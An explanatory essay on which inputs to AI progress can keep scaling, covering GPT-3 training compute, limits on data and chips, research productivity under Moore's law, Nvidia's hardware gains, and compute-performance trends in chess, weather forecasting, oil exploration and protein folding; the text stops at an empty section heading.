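# Which Inputs to AI Can Keep Growing, and Why Progress Comes to Depend on Scale

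## The inputs to an AI system and what it means for one to be limited

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind products such as ChatGPT, is a mathematical function that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Its predictions depend on a great many adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, a computer runs through a large body of text, compares each prediction with the word that actually follows, and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error, which is called the loss. The computation used for training is called training compute, and the further computation used each time the finished model gives an answer is called inference compute.

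An input to an AI system is anything whose increase can make the system more capable. There are five: parameters, data, computing power, money and research effort. Our World in Data's *Scaling up* (2025) attributes much of the recent improvement in AI to larger quantities of the first three, with scientific breakthroughs playing a smaller part than researchers once expected. An input is scalable if developers can keep multiplying it for as long as someone pays, and limited if it has a ceiling that more spending cannot raise. The distinction is not always clear, because an input that seems to be growing freely may contain a hidden limit.

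### One training run

GPT-3 is a convenient example because OpenAI published its size and the amount of text used to train it, figures that companies now mostly don't disclose. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., May 2020) reports that GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens of text. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and three English words make about four tokens.

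Those two numbers fix the training compute. When a token passes through the model, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards costs about twice as much again. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens = 6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹) ≈ 3 × 10²³ FLOP

where a FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. The formula leaves out the operation that relates the words of a passage to one another, which for models like this usually adds less than 10%.

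The cost of a training run then depends on how much compute it uses and the price of that compute. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* gives recent values: an Nvidia H100 chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, large training runs achieve 30–40% of that rate, and a typical cloud price is $2 per chip-hour. At 40%, one chip does 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations in an hour, so GPT-3's training would take about 220,000 chip-hours and cost roughly $440,000. OpenAI used older chips in 2020 and presumably paid much more. When Brown and colleagues found that a bug had left some benchmark questions in the training text, they kept the flawed model because retraining it cost too much.

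Research effort does not appear in the formula, but it changes how far a given amount of compute goes. The GPT-3 paper, which has 31 authors, describes filtering 45 terabytes of raw web text down to 570 gigabytes, because lightly filtered text made for worse training. It also describes choosing an architecture that reduced some of the computation, though neither step changed the formula's factor of six.

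A limit on one input reduces the benefit of adding more of the others. Extra compute goes into more parameters or more tokens, so it helps less if tokens run short. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) compares a model to a telescope, in which a wider aperture and a longer exposure improve the picture only if the incoming light carries an image and the instrument's own noise is low.

### Shares, stocks and quantities

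The 40% chip utilization in the cost estimate cannot rise above 100%. If engineers could get the chips working at their full rated speed, GPT-3 would need 87,000 chip-hours instead of 220,000, so the most they could gain is 2.5-fold. Even that is optimistic. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* reports the impression that it takes a lot of work just to keep utilization from falling as chips get faster and developers split each run across more of them.

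Shares are harder to spot when they sit inside a number that is growing explosively. Reinforcement learning is training in which a model tries tasks and a program adjusts it according to how well it did. Developers add it after pre-training, the long first stage of learning to predict text, and at the start it used very little compute. The philosopher Toby Ord worked out the consequences in October 2025: see Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?*. With pre-training compute set to 1, the arithmetic goes like this:

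| Reinforcement-learning compute | Total training compute | Rise in the total from the last tenfold step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | – |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09× |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8× |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5× |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2× |

The early tenfold increases in reinforcement learning add little to the total cost of training, but the later ones multiply it by almost ten. Ord estimates that developers had by then scaled reinforcement learning about a million-fold while at most doubling the total cost of training. Scaling it another million-fold would multiply that cost by a million. Epoch AI made the same point about growth rates. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 used ten times the reinforcement-learning compute of o1, released only four months earlier. That pace could not continue for several years, because it depended on reinforcement learning taking up a growing share of training compute. Once that share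 is large, reinforcement-learning compute can grow only about as fast as training compute as a whole, which is about fourfold a year.

Human writing is limited in another way. Money can pay for a more thorough search or for new writing, but it cannot increase the stock of what people have already written. Training also uses up that stock, in the sense that a model learns less from a text the second time than the first. GPT-3 shows the beginning of this. Its training used less than half of the 410 billion tokens of filtered web text, but went over the 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia 3.4 times, because Brown and colleagues accepted a little overfitting (learning the particular text too closely) in exchange for better material. So the best text was already scarce in 2020, even though there was web text to spare.

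Chips are different from both because factories can make more of them, and people can build more factories. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and the AI company Anthropic's spending on compute rose from $433 million in all of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. This kind of growth stops when money, energy or matter runs out. Parameters are scalable in the same sense, provided there is compute to train them, because they are only numbers in a computer's memory.

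### Three meanings of "without limit"

People who call an input unlimited may mean that physics allows more of it, that someone could pay for more of it, or that more of it would help even if the other inputs didn't grow. One of these claims can be true of an input while another is false.

The research organisation Forethought has made a rough estimate of how far AI can grow before it reaches physical limits, though it warns that it has limited confidence in its methods. Its *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) starts from Landauer's limit, a law of thermodynamics under which a joule of energy can erase at most about 3 × 10²⁰ bits. Allowing ten erasures per operation gives 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. Present chips manage about 10¹³, which leaves room for a bit more than six tenfold improvements. The number of chips on Earth could grow by about five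 more tenfold steps. AI now uses 0.1–0.3% of the world's electricity and could perhaps use a hundred times that, and solar power could raise the total energy supply some 3,000-fold. The hundredfold increase can happen only once, because it comes from AI taking a larger share of the supply. Forethought estimates that software could improve by about twelve tenfold steps, but this figure is much less certain because it rests on comparisons with how efficiently a human brain learns.

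Hardware allows eleven tenfold steps in total, so Ord's second million-fold expansion of reinforcement learning, which needs six, is physically possible. In practice, it is out of the question. By his estimate, xAI, which developed Grok 4, would have to replace each of the 200,000 chips in its data centre with five new data centres of the same size, then run them on five years of the whole world's electricity. Stanford HAI's *New Approach to Scaling Laws Could Change How AI Models Are Trained* (2026) cites estimates of hundreds of millions to a billion dollars for training a leading model once. A million times that is more than the world economy produces in a year.

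Usefulness is the meaning that people most often skip. Suppose a company could have as many researchers as it liked but no more compute for their experiments. Economists often describe such cases with a formula in which two inputs partly substitute for each other. With both measured relative to today and equally weighted, it reads:

pace of progress = (½ × researchers^ρ + ½ × compute^ρ)^(1/ρ)

A negative ρ means that each input needs the other. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* works through the case of ρ = −0.2. With compute held at 1, ten times as many researchers make progress 2.8 times as fast, and a thousand times as many make it about ten times as fast. As the number of researchers goes to infinity, their term vanishes and the pace approaches (½)⁻⁵, or 32 times the original (Forethought rounds to about 30). Whether AI research behaves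 this way is an open question, and the result is very sensitive to ρ, but the example shows how a fixed input can limit progress even when the other input can grow without limit. Progress can also be limited without a second purchasable input. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* points out that improving a factory takes several rounds of finding, making and testing changes, and that without better tools for dividing up the work, adding people cannot remove the time these rounds take.

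### Diminishing returns are not a ceiling

The 32-fold cap is a true ceiling. Much of what people say about AI "hitting a wall" concerns something else, namely returns that shrink without ever reaching an end. Two made-up scores show the difference:

| Input | Logarithmic score | Score with a ceiling of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 2 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 0.999 |

In both columns, each additional unit of input adds less than the one before. With enough input, the logarithmic score can pass any number, but the other score never passes 1. The two can look similar to a company with a finite budget, since a logarithmic score of 20 would take an input of 10²⁰. Forecasts for them should still differ, because cheaper inputs will keep raising the logarithmic score but will soon make little difference to the other.

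They are hard to tell apart using data, partly because the tests used to measure progress also have ceilings. Ord reads from OpenAI's charts that a hundredfold increase in inference compute raises a model's score on AIME, a mathematics competition, from about 20% to 80%, and that reinforcement learning needs a 10,000-fold increase for the same gain. The points lie near a straight line on a logarithmic scale, but they can't keep following it because no score can exceed 100%. We can therefore learn little about the model from a curve that flattens near that limit.

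Loss has a floor as well, because no predictor can foresee every next word. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Initiative on the Digital Economy (MIT IDE, 2026) summarises an analysis in which the gap in loss between the best-funded models and models trained on a fixed budget eventually shrinks. This result depends on the floor as well as on diminishing returns, because if returns were purely logarithmic, a company that always outspent its rival tenfold would keep the same lead for ever.

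In a November 2024 comment on Econlib's *The importance of diminishing returns*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern said that returns in AI had diminished from the start and that developers had used the measured curves to plan their models. On this view, what matters is how steeply returns diminish.

### The argument for dependence on scale

Put together, these distinctions yield an argument that AI progress must lean more and more on scale:

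1. Developers take the cheap improvements, the low-hanging fruit, first.
2. They can make each gain in a limited input only once.
3. As those gains run out, what remains is to multiply the scalable inputs.
4. Each equal gain in capability takes an equal multiple of those inputs.
5. Steady progress therefore needs exponentially growing resources.

Ord estimates that each of the jumps from GPT-1 to GPT-4 involved about a hundredfold increase in pre-training compute. An increase of that size takes 3.3 years if compute grows fourfold a year, and 6.6 years if it doubles each year. If budgets stopped growing and only the price of compute kept falling, at the rate Our World in Data reports (twice the computing speed per dollar every 2.5 years), it would take almost 17 years.

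Step 3 follows only if the easy improvements are running out and no new kinds appear, and these are the two weakest premises in the argument. *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* supports the first with sorting algorithms, which improved greatly between BubbleSort in 1956 and QuickSort in 1959 but only slightly with later methods such as Timsort (2002). Sorting is a favorable example, though, because mathematicians can prove a minimum number of comparisons for any method that sorts by comparing items, and QuickSort typically comes close to it. Nobody has proved anything comparable for learning from text. Even if the easy improvements come first, that doesn't show how many there are.

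Predictions that improvements to language models had run out have done badly so far. In December 2024, *Why LLM Advancements Have Slowed* claimed that the models had hit a wall and that future gains would be "slow, incremental, and hard-fought". Reasoning models were already showing otherwise. The leap from GPT-4o to o1 came from a new training method that took little additional training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*.

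A defender of the argument could fairly reply that reinforcement learning started from almost nothing, gave a burst of progress, and then, like other sources of easy gains, began to run out. By Ord's account, it was close to the end of its cheap phase by late 2025. The second premise could then be weakened from "no new kinds appear" to "new kinds appear too rarely to sustain progress between them", and the argument would still hold. How often they appear is hard to establish. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some of the usual assumptions changes estimates of software progress by close to a factor of ten.

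Much of the measured gain from better methods may come from a few changes whose benefit grows with a developer's compute. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* finds that when compute is held fixed at a small amount, 10¹⁸ FLOP, methods improve only about half as fast. If that is right, growth in compute keeps making new improvements in methods possible, and a slowdown in compute would also slow the gains from research.

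## How Moore's law was kept going

The history of computer chips is an unusually long test of the argument that progress comes to depend on scale. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors (the tiny switches that do the computing) on a chip doubles about every two years. It held for roughly half a century because semiconductor companies treated each doubling as a target and paid for the research to reach it.

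### Eighteen times the researchers

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, the economists Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) measured how much research keeping Moore's law going took. They wanted to calculate research productivity, the rate of improvement per unit of research effort, so they needed numbers for both the improvement rate and the research effort.

They measured improvement by the growth rate of the transistor count. Doubling every two years means growing about 35% a year with continuous compounding (41% from one year to the next), and they treated this rate as constant from 1971 to 2014. They measured effort by adding up the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers around the world, then dividing it by the average income of American men with a college degree. The result is an "effective" number of researchers, the number those firms could have hired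 if they had spent the whole budget on salaries. Dividing by a wage removes the effect of rising pay and gives less weight to less able recruits, who earn less.

The effective number of researchers rose 18-fold over the period while chips kept improving at the same 35% a year. Research productivity therefore fell 18-fold, or 6.8% a year, which means it halved about every ten years.

How far research productivity fell depends on whose research is counted. Three quarters of Intel's patents were for semiconductors in 1970 but only 8% in 2010, so much of its later research may have had little to do with transistor density. When Bloom and colleagues weighted each firm's spending by its share of semiconductor patents, the rise in research effort shrank to 8-fold. A broader count gave a 26-fold rise. Counting Intel alone gave 347-fold, but the company did only 0.4% of the industry's research in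 1971, so that figure mostly reflects its own growth.

Research productivity for crop yields, measured the same way, fell by roughly 4–6% a year. In medicine, the years of life saved per clinical trial also fell for cancer and heart disease. Research productivity across the US economy has fallen 41-fold since the 1930s, so the country has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growing at the same rate.

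### A formula for research that gets harder

Bloom and colleagues start from a piece of accounting:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

Many economic models assume that research productivity is constant. In that case a fixed staff could keep transistor counts doubling for ever, and 18 times the staff would have made them grow 18 times as fast. Since nothing of the kind happened, Bloom and colleagues turn to a version in which productivity falls as the technology improves:

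g = α × S × A^(−β)

Here A is the level of the technology (transistors per chip), g is its growth rate, S is the number of researchers and α is a constant. The exponent β sets how quickly research gets harder. If β is zero, the formula reduces to the constant-productivity case.

For g to stay the same, S has to rise exactly as fast as A^(−β) falls. When A grows at rate g, A^β grows at rate β × g, so steady growth requires:

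growth rate of researchers = β × g

For chips, research effort grew 6.8% a year and density grew 35%, so β is about 0.2. Each doubling of density raises the number of researchers needed for the next doubling by about 15% (a factor of 2^0.2). Density doubled more than 21 times between 1971 and 2014, so the number of researchers needed grew nearly 20-fold.

Chips were an easy case by this measure. Bloom and colleagues estimated β for the whole US economy at 3.4, which means that each doubling of the economy's productivity makes the next about ten times as hard. Research productivity fell faster in semiconductors only because chips went through many more doublings.

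The formula also shows what would have happened if the companies had never expanded their research. With S fixed, g can change only because A does. A grows at rate g, which makes g itself shrink at rate β × g, and the solution is:

g(t) = g₀ / (1 + β × g₀ × t)

where g₀ is the starting growth rate and t is the number of years. With β × g₀ equal to 0.068, growth falls to half its starting rate after 1/0.068, or about 15 years. The table gives approximate results for the whole period:

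| Years since the freeze | Growth rate with frozen staff | Density with frozen staff (start = 1) | Density if it doubles every two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35% | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 21% | 14 | 32 |
| 20 | 15% | 80 | 1,000 |
| 43 | 9% | 1,000 | 3 million |

If the number of researchers had stayed at its 1971 level, chips would have become about a thousand times as dense by 2014, instead of three million times. They would still have been improving, because the returns to research were diminishing but had no ceiling.

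The 15-year figure assumes that twice as many researchers produce twice as many ideas. If researchers partly duplicate each other's work, the growth in staff contributed less than it seems to have, and freezing staff numbers would have slowed progress less. Bloom and colleagues test a version in which S enters the formula as S^¾. Growth then takes about 20 years to halve.

### What counts as an idea

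The economist Brad DeLong (2017), in *Must-Read*, thought the framing odd. By his count, chip density had doubled 25 times since the early 1970s, making chips 32 million times as dense. He saw no reason to be surprised that going from 32 million to 64 million takes 25 times as many researchers (the figure in an early draft) as going from one to two. He said that being easy to write down doesn't make exponential growth models the right default.

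Guzey, Rischel and colleagues quantify this objection in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* by assuming that each idea adds a fixed number of transistors instead of a fixed percentage. Chips were gaining transistors over a million times faster in 2014 than in 1971, with 18 times as many researchers. Under that assumption, the same data imply that research productivity rose about 64,000-fold instead of falling.

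They also accuse Bloom and colleagues of changing the unit to suit the case. Life expectancy and crop yields have both risen along a straight line, but the paper measures medical progress in years of life added and growth in crop yields in percentages. If economists choose a unit in which output looks flat, they will find falling productivity wherever the number of researchers grows.

Bloom and colleagues concede part of this. They call their definition of an idea convenient and say that a more accurate title might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, a review of this research in the newsletter What's New Under the Sun, adds that the exponential baseline is less arbitrary than it looks. Researchers' computers and laboratory equipment improve as the economy grows, so a fixed number of people might well keep up a steady percentage gain, as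 the growth models that Bloom and colleagues were testing predict.

The dispute matters less for forecasting than it seems. Multiplying the formula by A gives the number of transistors added each year:

transistors added per year = α × S × A^(1−β)

A fixed research staff adds the same number of transistors every year if β is 1, the case DeLong finds natural, and the same percentage if β is 0. The measured value of 0.2 is much closer to 0. If β had been 1, the industry would have needed three million times as many researchers to keep the doublings coming, rather than 18 times as many. People can disagree about whether to call this "harder", but the word they choose doesn't change the number of researchers needed per doubling.

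The 18-fold rise in research effort may not be well measured. Guzey and colleagues list four adjustments that together turn it into a fall by half. The first, weighting by patents, reduces the rise to 8-fold. The other three are guesses that half of the remaining research went into other semiconductor products such as solar cells, that the typical researcher became only a quarter as inventive because the best people left for software, and that ageing companies made everyone half as effective. Guzey and colleagues themselves say that constant staffing is extremely unlikely. Similarly, according to the newsletter, the headline figure is consistent with constant research productivity only if the share of semiconductor research devoted to density fell from 100% to about 5%.

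However, the smaller adjustments are plausible, and they change the answer. With a constant number of staff, growth would take about 21 years to halve if effort rose 8-fold, and about 31 years if it rose 4-fold.

The economy-wide result is less well supported than the one for chips. It measures improvement by total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labor and capital, which recessions and management also affect. Guzey and colleagues point out that this measure fell by about 2% in the United States between 1973 and 1982, while the number of transistors on a chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000. Only an economy-wide measure could show whether new fields make up for exhausted ones. Without a reliable one, the evidence for falling research productivity is strongest within a single technology, where nobody expected the easy improvements to last.

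### Where Nvidia's thousandfold gain came from

AI chips kept getting faster after the established technology slowed down. According to Asterisk's *How Hardware Affects AI Progress*, the cost of a transistor stopped falling around 2011 and has since risen. Nvidia's chips still became a thousand times faster at AI calculations over the following decade. Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, split this gain into four factors in *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023) and later extended the account to the company's Blackwell chips in a talk for the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026).

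| Source of the gain | 2012 to the H100 (about 10 years) | 2012 to Blackwell (about 12 years) |
|---|---|---|
| Number formats | 16× | 32× |
| Specialised instructions | 12.5× | about 13× |
| Manufacturing process | 2.5× | 3× |
| Sparsity | 2× | 2× |
| Two pieces of silicon per chip | – | 2× |
| Total | 1,000× | 5,000× |

(Dally doesn't give the 13 for instructions in the later talk; it is what remains after dividing out the other factors.)

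The number format sets how many bits, or binary digits, the chip uses for each number. Nvidia designed its 2012 chips for graphics and scientific computing, with 32-bit arithmetic. Neural networks can use much less precise numbers, so the company moved to 16 bits, then 8, then 4. A chip multiplies two numbers by combining every bit of one with every bit of the other, so halving the bits cuts the work to about a quarter.

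Specialised instructions reduce the energy a chip uses on overhead. Before a chip can calculate, it has to fetch an instruction, decode it and fetch the numbers, which takes about 30 picojoules. A simple multiply-and-add takes only 1.5 picojoules, so early chips used 20 times as much energy on overhead as on arithmetic. Nvidia then introduced instructions that multiply whole blocks of numbers, so a chip performs 128 operations for each round of overhead.

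Sparsity means skipping multiplications by zero. Engineers set half of a model's parameters to zero in a regular pattern so that the chip can skip them. The manufacturing process, the part closest to Moore's law, contributed surprisingly little. Dally says the spacing of the metal wires shrank by slightly less than a factor of three, although the industry's names for its processes went from "28 nanometre" to "4 nanometre", which suggests a sevenfold improvement.

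The total is consistent with the chips' rated speeds, which rose from about 4 trillion operations a second in 2012 to 4,000 trillion for the H100. However, the first figure is for 32-bit arithmetic, while the second is for 8-bit arithmetic and includes multiplications the chip skipped. The split between the factors is also approximate. Dally attributes a fourfold gain to each halving of the number of bits, because multiplication then uses less energy, but the H100 runs only twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16. In his later totals, he counts the step from 8 bits to 4 as only a twofold gain.

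### Which of these gains can happen again

Improving instructions can save little more energy. Instruction overhead has fallen from 2,000% of the energy spent on arithmetic to about 11%, so removing the rest would save only a tenth of the combined energy. Instruction overhead is the clearest case of a limited input, because engineers have already driven it close to zero. This limit explains why Dally's factor for instructions hardly changed between the H100 and Blackwell.

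Number formats can shrink only a little further, since two more halvings would take them from 4 bits to 1. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets* describes a 4-bit format as the smallest that still fits the standard for floating-point numbers, the computer version of scientific notation. Reaching 4 bits was already difficult because they can represent only 16 different values. Nvidia cuts off rare extreme numbers so that it can place those values where most of the numbers lie, which Dally says makes 4 bits almost as accurate as 6. It also gives every group of 16 numbers its own scale factor, which adds half a bit per number. Better formats could still help. Dally favors logarithmic numbers, which turn multiplication into addition and have a worst-case error of 9% at 4 bits, compared with 13% for floating point.

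Sparsity could in principle double the speed again, if models could do without half of their remaining parameters. Dally and a colleague found a decade ago that they could remove most of a network's connections without losing accuracy. But it is hard to make hardware benefit from this, because chips work best on regular patterns, and the speedup from sparsity has stayed at a factor of two since Nvidia introduced it.

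Only the manufacturing process has a record of repeated improvement, and that improvement has become slow. Its threefold gain over twelve years is about 10% a year, while the total 5,000-fold gain is about a doubling every year. Asterisk expected transistors to reach the physical limits of shrinking around 2030, though manufacturers can also stack them in layers. Using two pieces of silicon can be repeated too, but it means buying more hardware and counting it as one chip.

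Recent chips show how much these distinctions matter. According to the *NVIDIA GPU Architectures Series*, Blackwell's B200 performs about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16 bits with no skipped multiplications, 2.25 times as many as the H100. But the B200 contains two pieces of silicon instead of one and uses 1,000 watts instead of 700, so the gain is about 1.6-fold per watt and only 1.1-fold per piece of silicon, compared with the fivefold rise in Dally's headline number. The next version, the B300, is over 50% faster than the B200 at 4 bits. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, explains that Nvidia achieved this by replacing many of the circuits for the 64-bit arithmetic that scientists use. Nvidia can't repeat this once those circuits are gone.

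In *Heeding Huang's Law*, an article for Nvidia's blog, Merritt reports that Dally is confident rapid gains will continue, though each generation of chips will need new ideas. The past decade gives him some support, since his engineers found new sources of speed just as the old one was failing. But much of that speed came from adapting a general-purpose chip to a single job, which they can't do again from the same starting point. Reducing the energy used for arithmetic also helps less than it used to. In an experimental Nvidia AI chip, arithmetic used 47% of the energy, so even if it used none, the chip's efficiency would not quite double unless moving data also took less energy.

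Better chips alone did not meet the demand from AI developers. Dally estimates that the compute used to train a leading model rose by a factor of 10 million between 2012 and 2024. Individual chips became 5,000 times faster, and developers got the remaining factor of 2,000 by running more chips at once.

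## Computing power in chess, weather forecasting and oil exploration

Chess programmers, weather forecasters and oil companies have for decades bought ever larger computers in the hope of better results, as AI developers do now. Some of them kept records of how much computing they used and what results they got. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) collects these records for five fields and estimates how much performance improves with each tenfold increase in computing power.

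| Field | Measure of performance | Gain per tenfold increase | Growth in computing per year | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Elo rating | 242 points | 38% | 88% |
| Go | Elo rating | 246 points | 95% | 49% |
| Three-day weather forecasts | Temperature error | 0.33°F less | 51% | 94% |
| Protein folding | Score out of 100 | 6.7 points | 145% | 87% |
| Oil exploration (BP) | Wells that find oil | 43 percentage points | 70% | 85% |

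Elo is a rating system in which the gap between two players' ratings predicts their results. A player rated 242 points above an opponent should score about 80%. The last column gives the share of the variation in performance that a straight line accounts for when computing power is on a logarithmic scale.

The US weather agency, NOAA, increased its computing power nearly a trillion-fold between 1956 and 2017. The error in its three-day temperature forecasts fell from 5.8°F in 1972 to 3.0°F in 2017, or by a third of a degree for each tenfold increase in computing power. If that trend continues, halving the error again would take about 35,000 times as much computing power, which is 25 years of growth at the usual rate.

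### Why looking ahead costs so much

A chess program looks ahead through possible moves and judges how good the resulting positions are. Suppose each player always has 10 moves to choose from. Looking four moves ahead (counting both players' moves) means examining 10⁴ = 10,000 positions, and looking six ahead means examining a million. With b choices per move and a depth of d moves:

positions = b^d, so d = log(positions) / log(b)

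If a chess program considers ten moves at each position, it needs ten times as much computing power to search one move deeper. If each extra move of depth adds about the same number of rating points, the rating rises linearly with the logarithm of computing power. Programmers can make the program skip unpromising moves, but the computation required still grows exponentially with depth. The search grows even faster in Go, which has about 130,000 possible positions after one move by each player, compared with 400 in chess.

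Weather forecasters divide the atmosphere into blocks, and halving the size of the blocks in all three dimensions takes eight times the computation. By that rule, the European forecasting centre's move from 210-kilometre blocks in 1979 to 9-kilometre blocks in 2016 took about 13,000 times as much. The computation grows quickly, but not exponentially as it does with the branching tree in chess, so the logarithmic result for weather must also reflect diminishing benefits from finer blocks.

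### Logarithms and power laws

Economists usually assume a power law, in which output depends on labor (L), capital (K) and, in this version, computing (C):

output = A × L^α × K^β × C^γ

Under this formula, a tenfold increase in computing power multiplies output by 10^γ, whereas in a logarithmic relation it adds a fixed amount. Thompson and colleagues present their results as evidence for a logarithmic relation, but they also fitted power laws, which did about as well. The power law explains less of the variation than the logarithm in chess (80% against 88%) but more in Go (63% against 49%).

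The choice between a logarithm and a power law makes little practical difference over the range of the data, because the fitted values of the power law's exponent, γ, are tiny, between 0.02 and 0.11. With γ at 0.05, doubling output takes about a million times as much computing. For ordinary physical capital, where estimates of the exponent run from 0.25 to 0.4, doubling output takes only 6 to 16 times as much capital. The two curves would separate if extrapolated far enough. For a chess program that examines 100 million positions a second, both formulas give a rating of about 3,000. With a million times more computing, the logarithm gives about 4,500 and the power law roughly 5,900.

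The chess result also depends on the unit of measurement, as Bloom and colleagues' estimates of research productivity did. Elo is a logarithmic scale on which a gain of 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten. A gain of 242 points per tenfold increase in computing therefore means that the odds of beating a fixed opponent grow as computing^0.6, a power law with a large exponent. This objection is weaker for weather and oil, because people care directly about degrees of error and dry wells.

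### Running to stand still at BP

Oil companies send shock waves into the ground and record the echoes from the rock below. Computers turn these recordings into a map, and by 1982 they could do so in three dimensions. Drillers find oil about 70% of the time with such a map and 30–35% of the time without one. Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate that an offshore well costs $650 million on average, so drilling a well that finds no oil is expensive.

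They studied BP's exploratory offshore wells and estimated two opposing effects. Ten times as much computing raised the success rate by 43 percentage points, but with computing held fixed, the rate fell by 14 points a year as companies used up the easy sites. Together:

yearly change in success rate = 43 × log₁₀(growth factor of computing) − 14

The change is zero when the growth factor is 10^(14/43), or about 2.1. To keep its success rate steady, BP would have had to use 2.1 times as much computing each year as the year before, or 1,800 times as much after a decade. Even if the price of computing had halved every two years, BP's spending on it would have had to grow by about 50% a year.

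BP's computing power grew by 70% a year. That adds about 10 points a year, so by this formula its success rate should have fallen by 4 points a year. From 1999 to 2020, when BP's computing power grew 200,000-fold, the formula gives a gain of 228 points from computing and a loss of 294 from the passage of time. A success rate can't change by more than 100 points, and two implausibly large effects that nearly cancel suggest that the regression couldn't separate them properly. BP expanded its computers so steadily that the calendar year alone explains 94% of the variation in the logarithm of their power, which makes it very hard to distinguish the effect of more computing from the effect of time.

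Thompson and colleagues also ran a version of the analysis that compares changes between successive observations instead of levels, and the gain per tenfold increase in computing dropped from 43 points to 22. If the decline were still 14 points a year, BP would have to multiply its computing by 4.3 each year to offset it, though if computing helps less, the decline is probably slower too. The data also come only from BP. Thompson and colleagues planned to study four companies, but ExxonMobil and Total had too few data points, and Chevron's recorded success rate often jumped between 0 and 100% from one year to the next. The figure of 2.1 is best taken as an illustration of how a scalable input can make up for a shrinking stock of easy opportunities.

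### How much of the credit belongs to computing

Performance and computing power both rose for decades, so they would be correlated even if neither caused the other. Thompson and colleagues rely mainly on experiments by the computers' owners to show that more computing power improved performance. For example, NOAA can test whether a computer twice as fast would help by letting a forecast that normally takes one hour run for two and checking whether it improves. In MIT News' *Q&A*, Thompson adds that NOAA's forecasts jump in quality when it installs a much bigger computer.

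These tests are good evidence that computing helps, but they don't establish how much of the past improvement came from it. A regression on computing alone also counts the effects of anything else that rose at the same time, such as better software or more weather satellites. Thompson says in the interview that users have to keep redesigning their algorithms to take advantage of 10 or 100 times more computing, so the 49–94% includes much of the benefit of that work. In Go, a new algorithm gave programmers more reason to use supercomputers than earlier methods had. They introduced the algorithm, Monte Carlo tree search, in 2006. It evaluates moves by playing out many random continuations. Two years later, the developers of the program MoGo combined it with supercomputers.

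Comparing successive changes is a stricter test, because two steady trends can't produce a correlation by themselves. The result for Go holds up well, at 209 points per tenfold increase in computing power. The effect on three-day weather forecasts falls to 0.21°F, and forecasts for four to seven days ahead show no clear effect. In chess, the gain drops from 242 points to 93, which is barely distinguishable from zero.

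In chess, the share of progress credited to computing depends on how many rating points each tenfold increase in computing is estimated to add. Ratings rose by 37.6 points a year while computing grew by 38% a year, or 0.14 of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale. If a tenfold increase adds 242 points, computing accounts for 34 of the 37.6 points, but if it adds 93, computing accounts for only 13. The 93-point estimate may be too low, since programmers need time to adapt their software to new machines.

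### AlphaFold 2

Proteins are chains of smaller molecules that fold into complicated shapes, and biologists want to predict the shape from the sequence of molecules. Every two years, a contest called CASP gives participants the sequences of proteins whose shapes are still unpublished. Its main score runs from 0 to 100 and is roughly the percentage of the chain that a prediction puts in the right place.

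*Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2021) reports that the best predictions for the hardest proteins scored a little over 60 in 2018. At the next contest, CASP14, the trend line for those proteins reached about 85, almost entirely because of DeepMind's AI system AlphaFold 2. At 6.7 points per tenfold increase in computing, a gain of 25 points should take about 5,000 times as much computing.

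DeepMind's *AlphaFold* (2020) attributes the improvement to new neural network designs. The company trained the system for a few weeks on hardware equivalent to 100–200 graphics chips, which it calls modest by the standards of large AI models. Thompson disagrees that this broke from the trend, and told MIT News that AlphaFold's improvements are "well-predicted by the massive increases in computing power they use".

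That is weak support for his view, because the trend line rests on only five systems, two of which are versions of AlphaFold. A line fitted partly to AlphaFold 2 will pass near it. Only five of about 200 papers included enough information to estimate computing power, and Thompson and colleagues had to guess the figure for the first AlphaFold from a different system.

Rosetta@home, which runs on volunteers' computers, provides a better test because its researchers added computing without changing the method. In their text, Thompson and colleagues report a gain of 3% per tenfold increase in computing for the hardest proteins, but their table shows a tenth of that. Even if the true gain is 3 points out of 100, raising the score from Rosetta's baseline of 32 to AlphaFold 2's median of 87 would take 18 tenfold increases, which no one could have paid for.

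AlphaFold 2 is therefore strong evidence that a field doesn't have to keep scaling up its existing method. It is weaker evidence that progress can do without scale, since the new method needed fast AI chips and about 170,000 protein structures that biologists had already worked out by experiment. About two thirds of AlphaFold 2's predictions in CASP scored above 90, a level comparable in accuracy to laboratory measurements. That leaves little room for better methods or more computing to raise the score, so CASP can't show much about what comes next.

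### Kasparov's level on a 1994 personal computer

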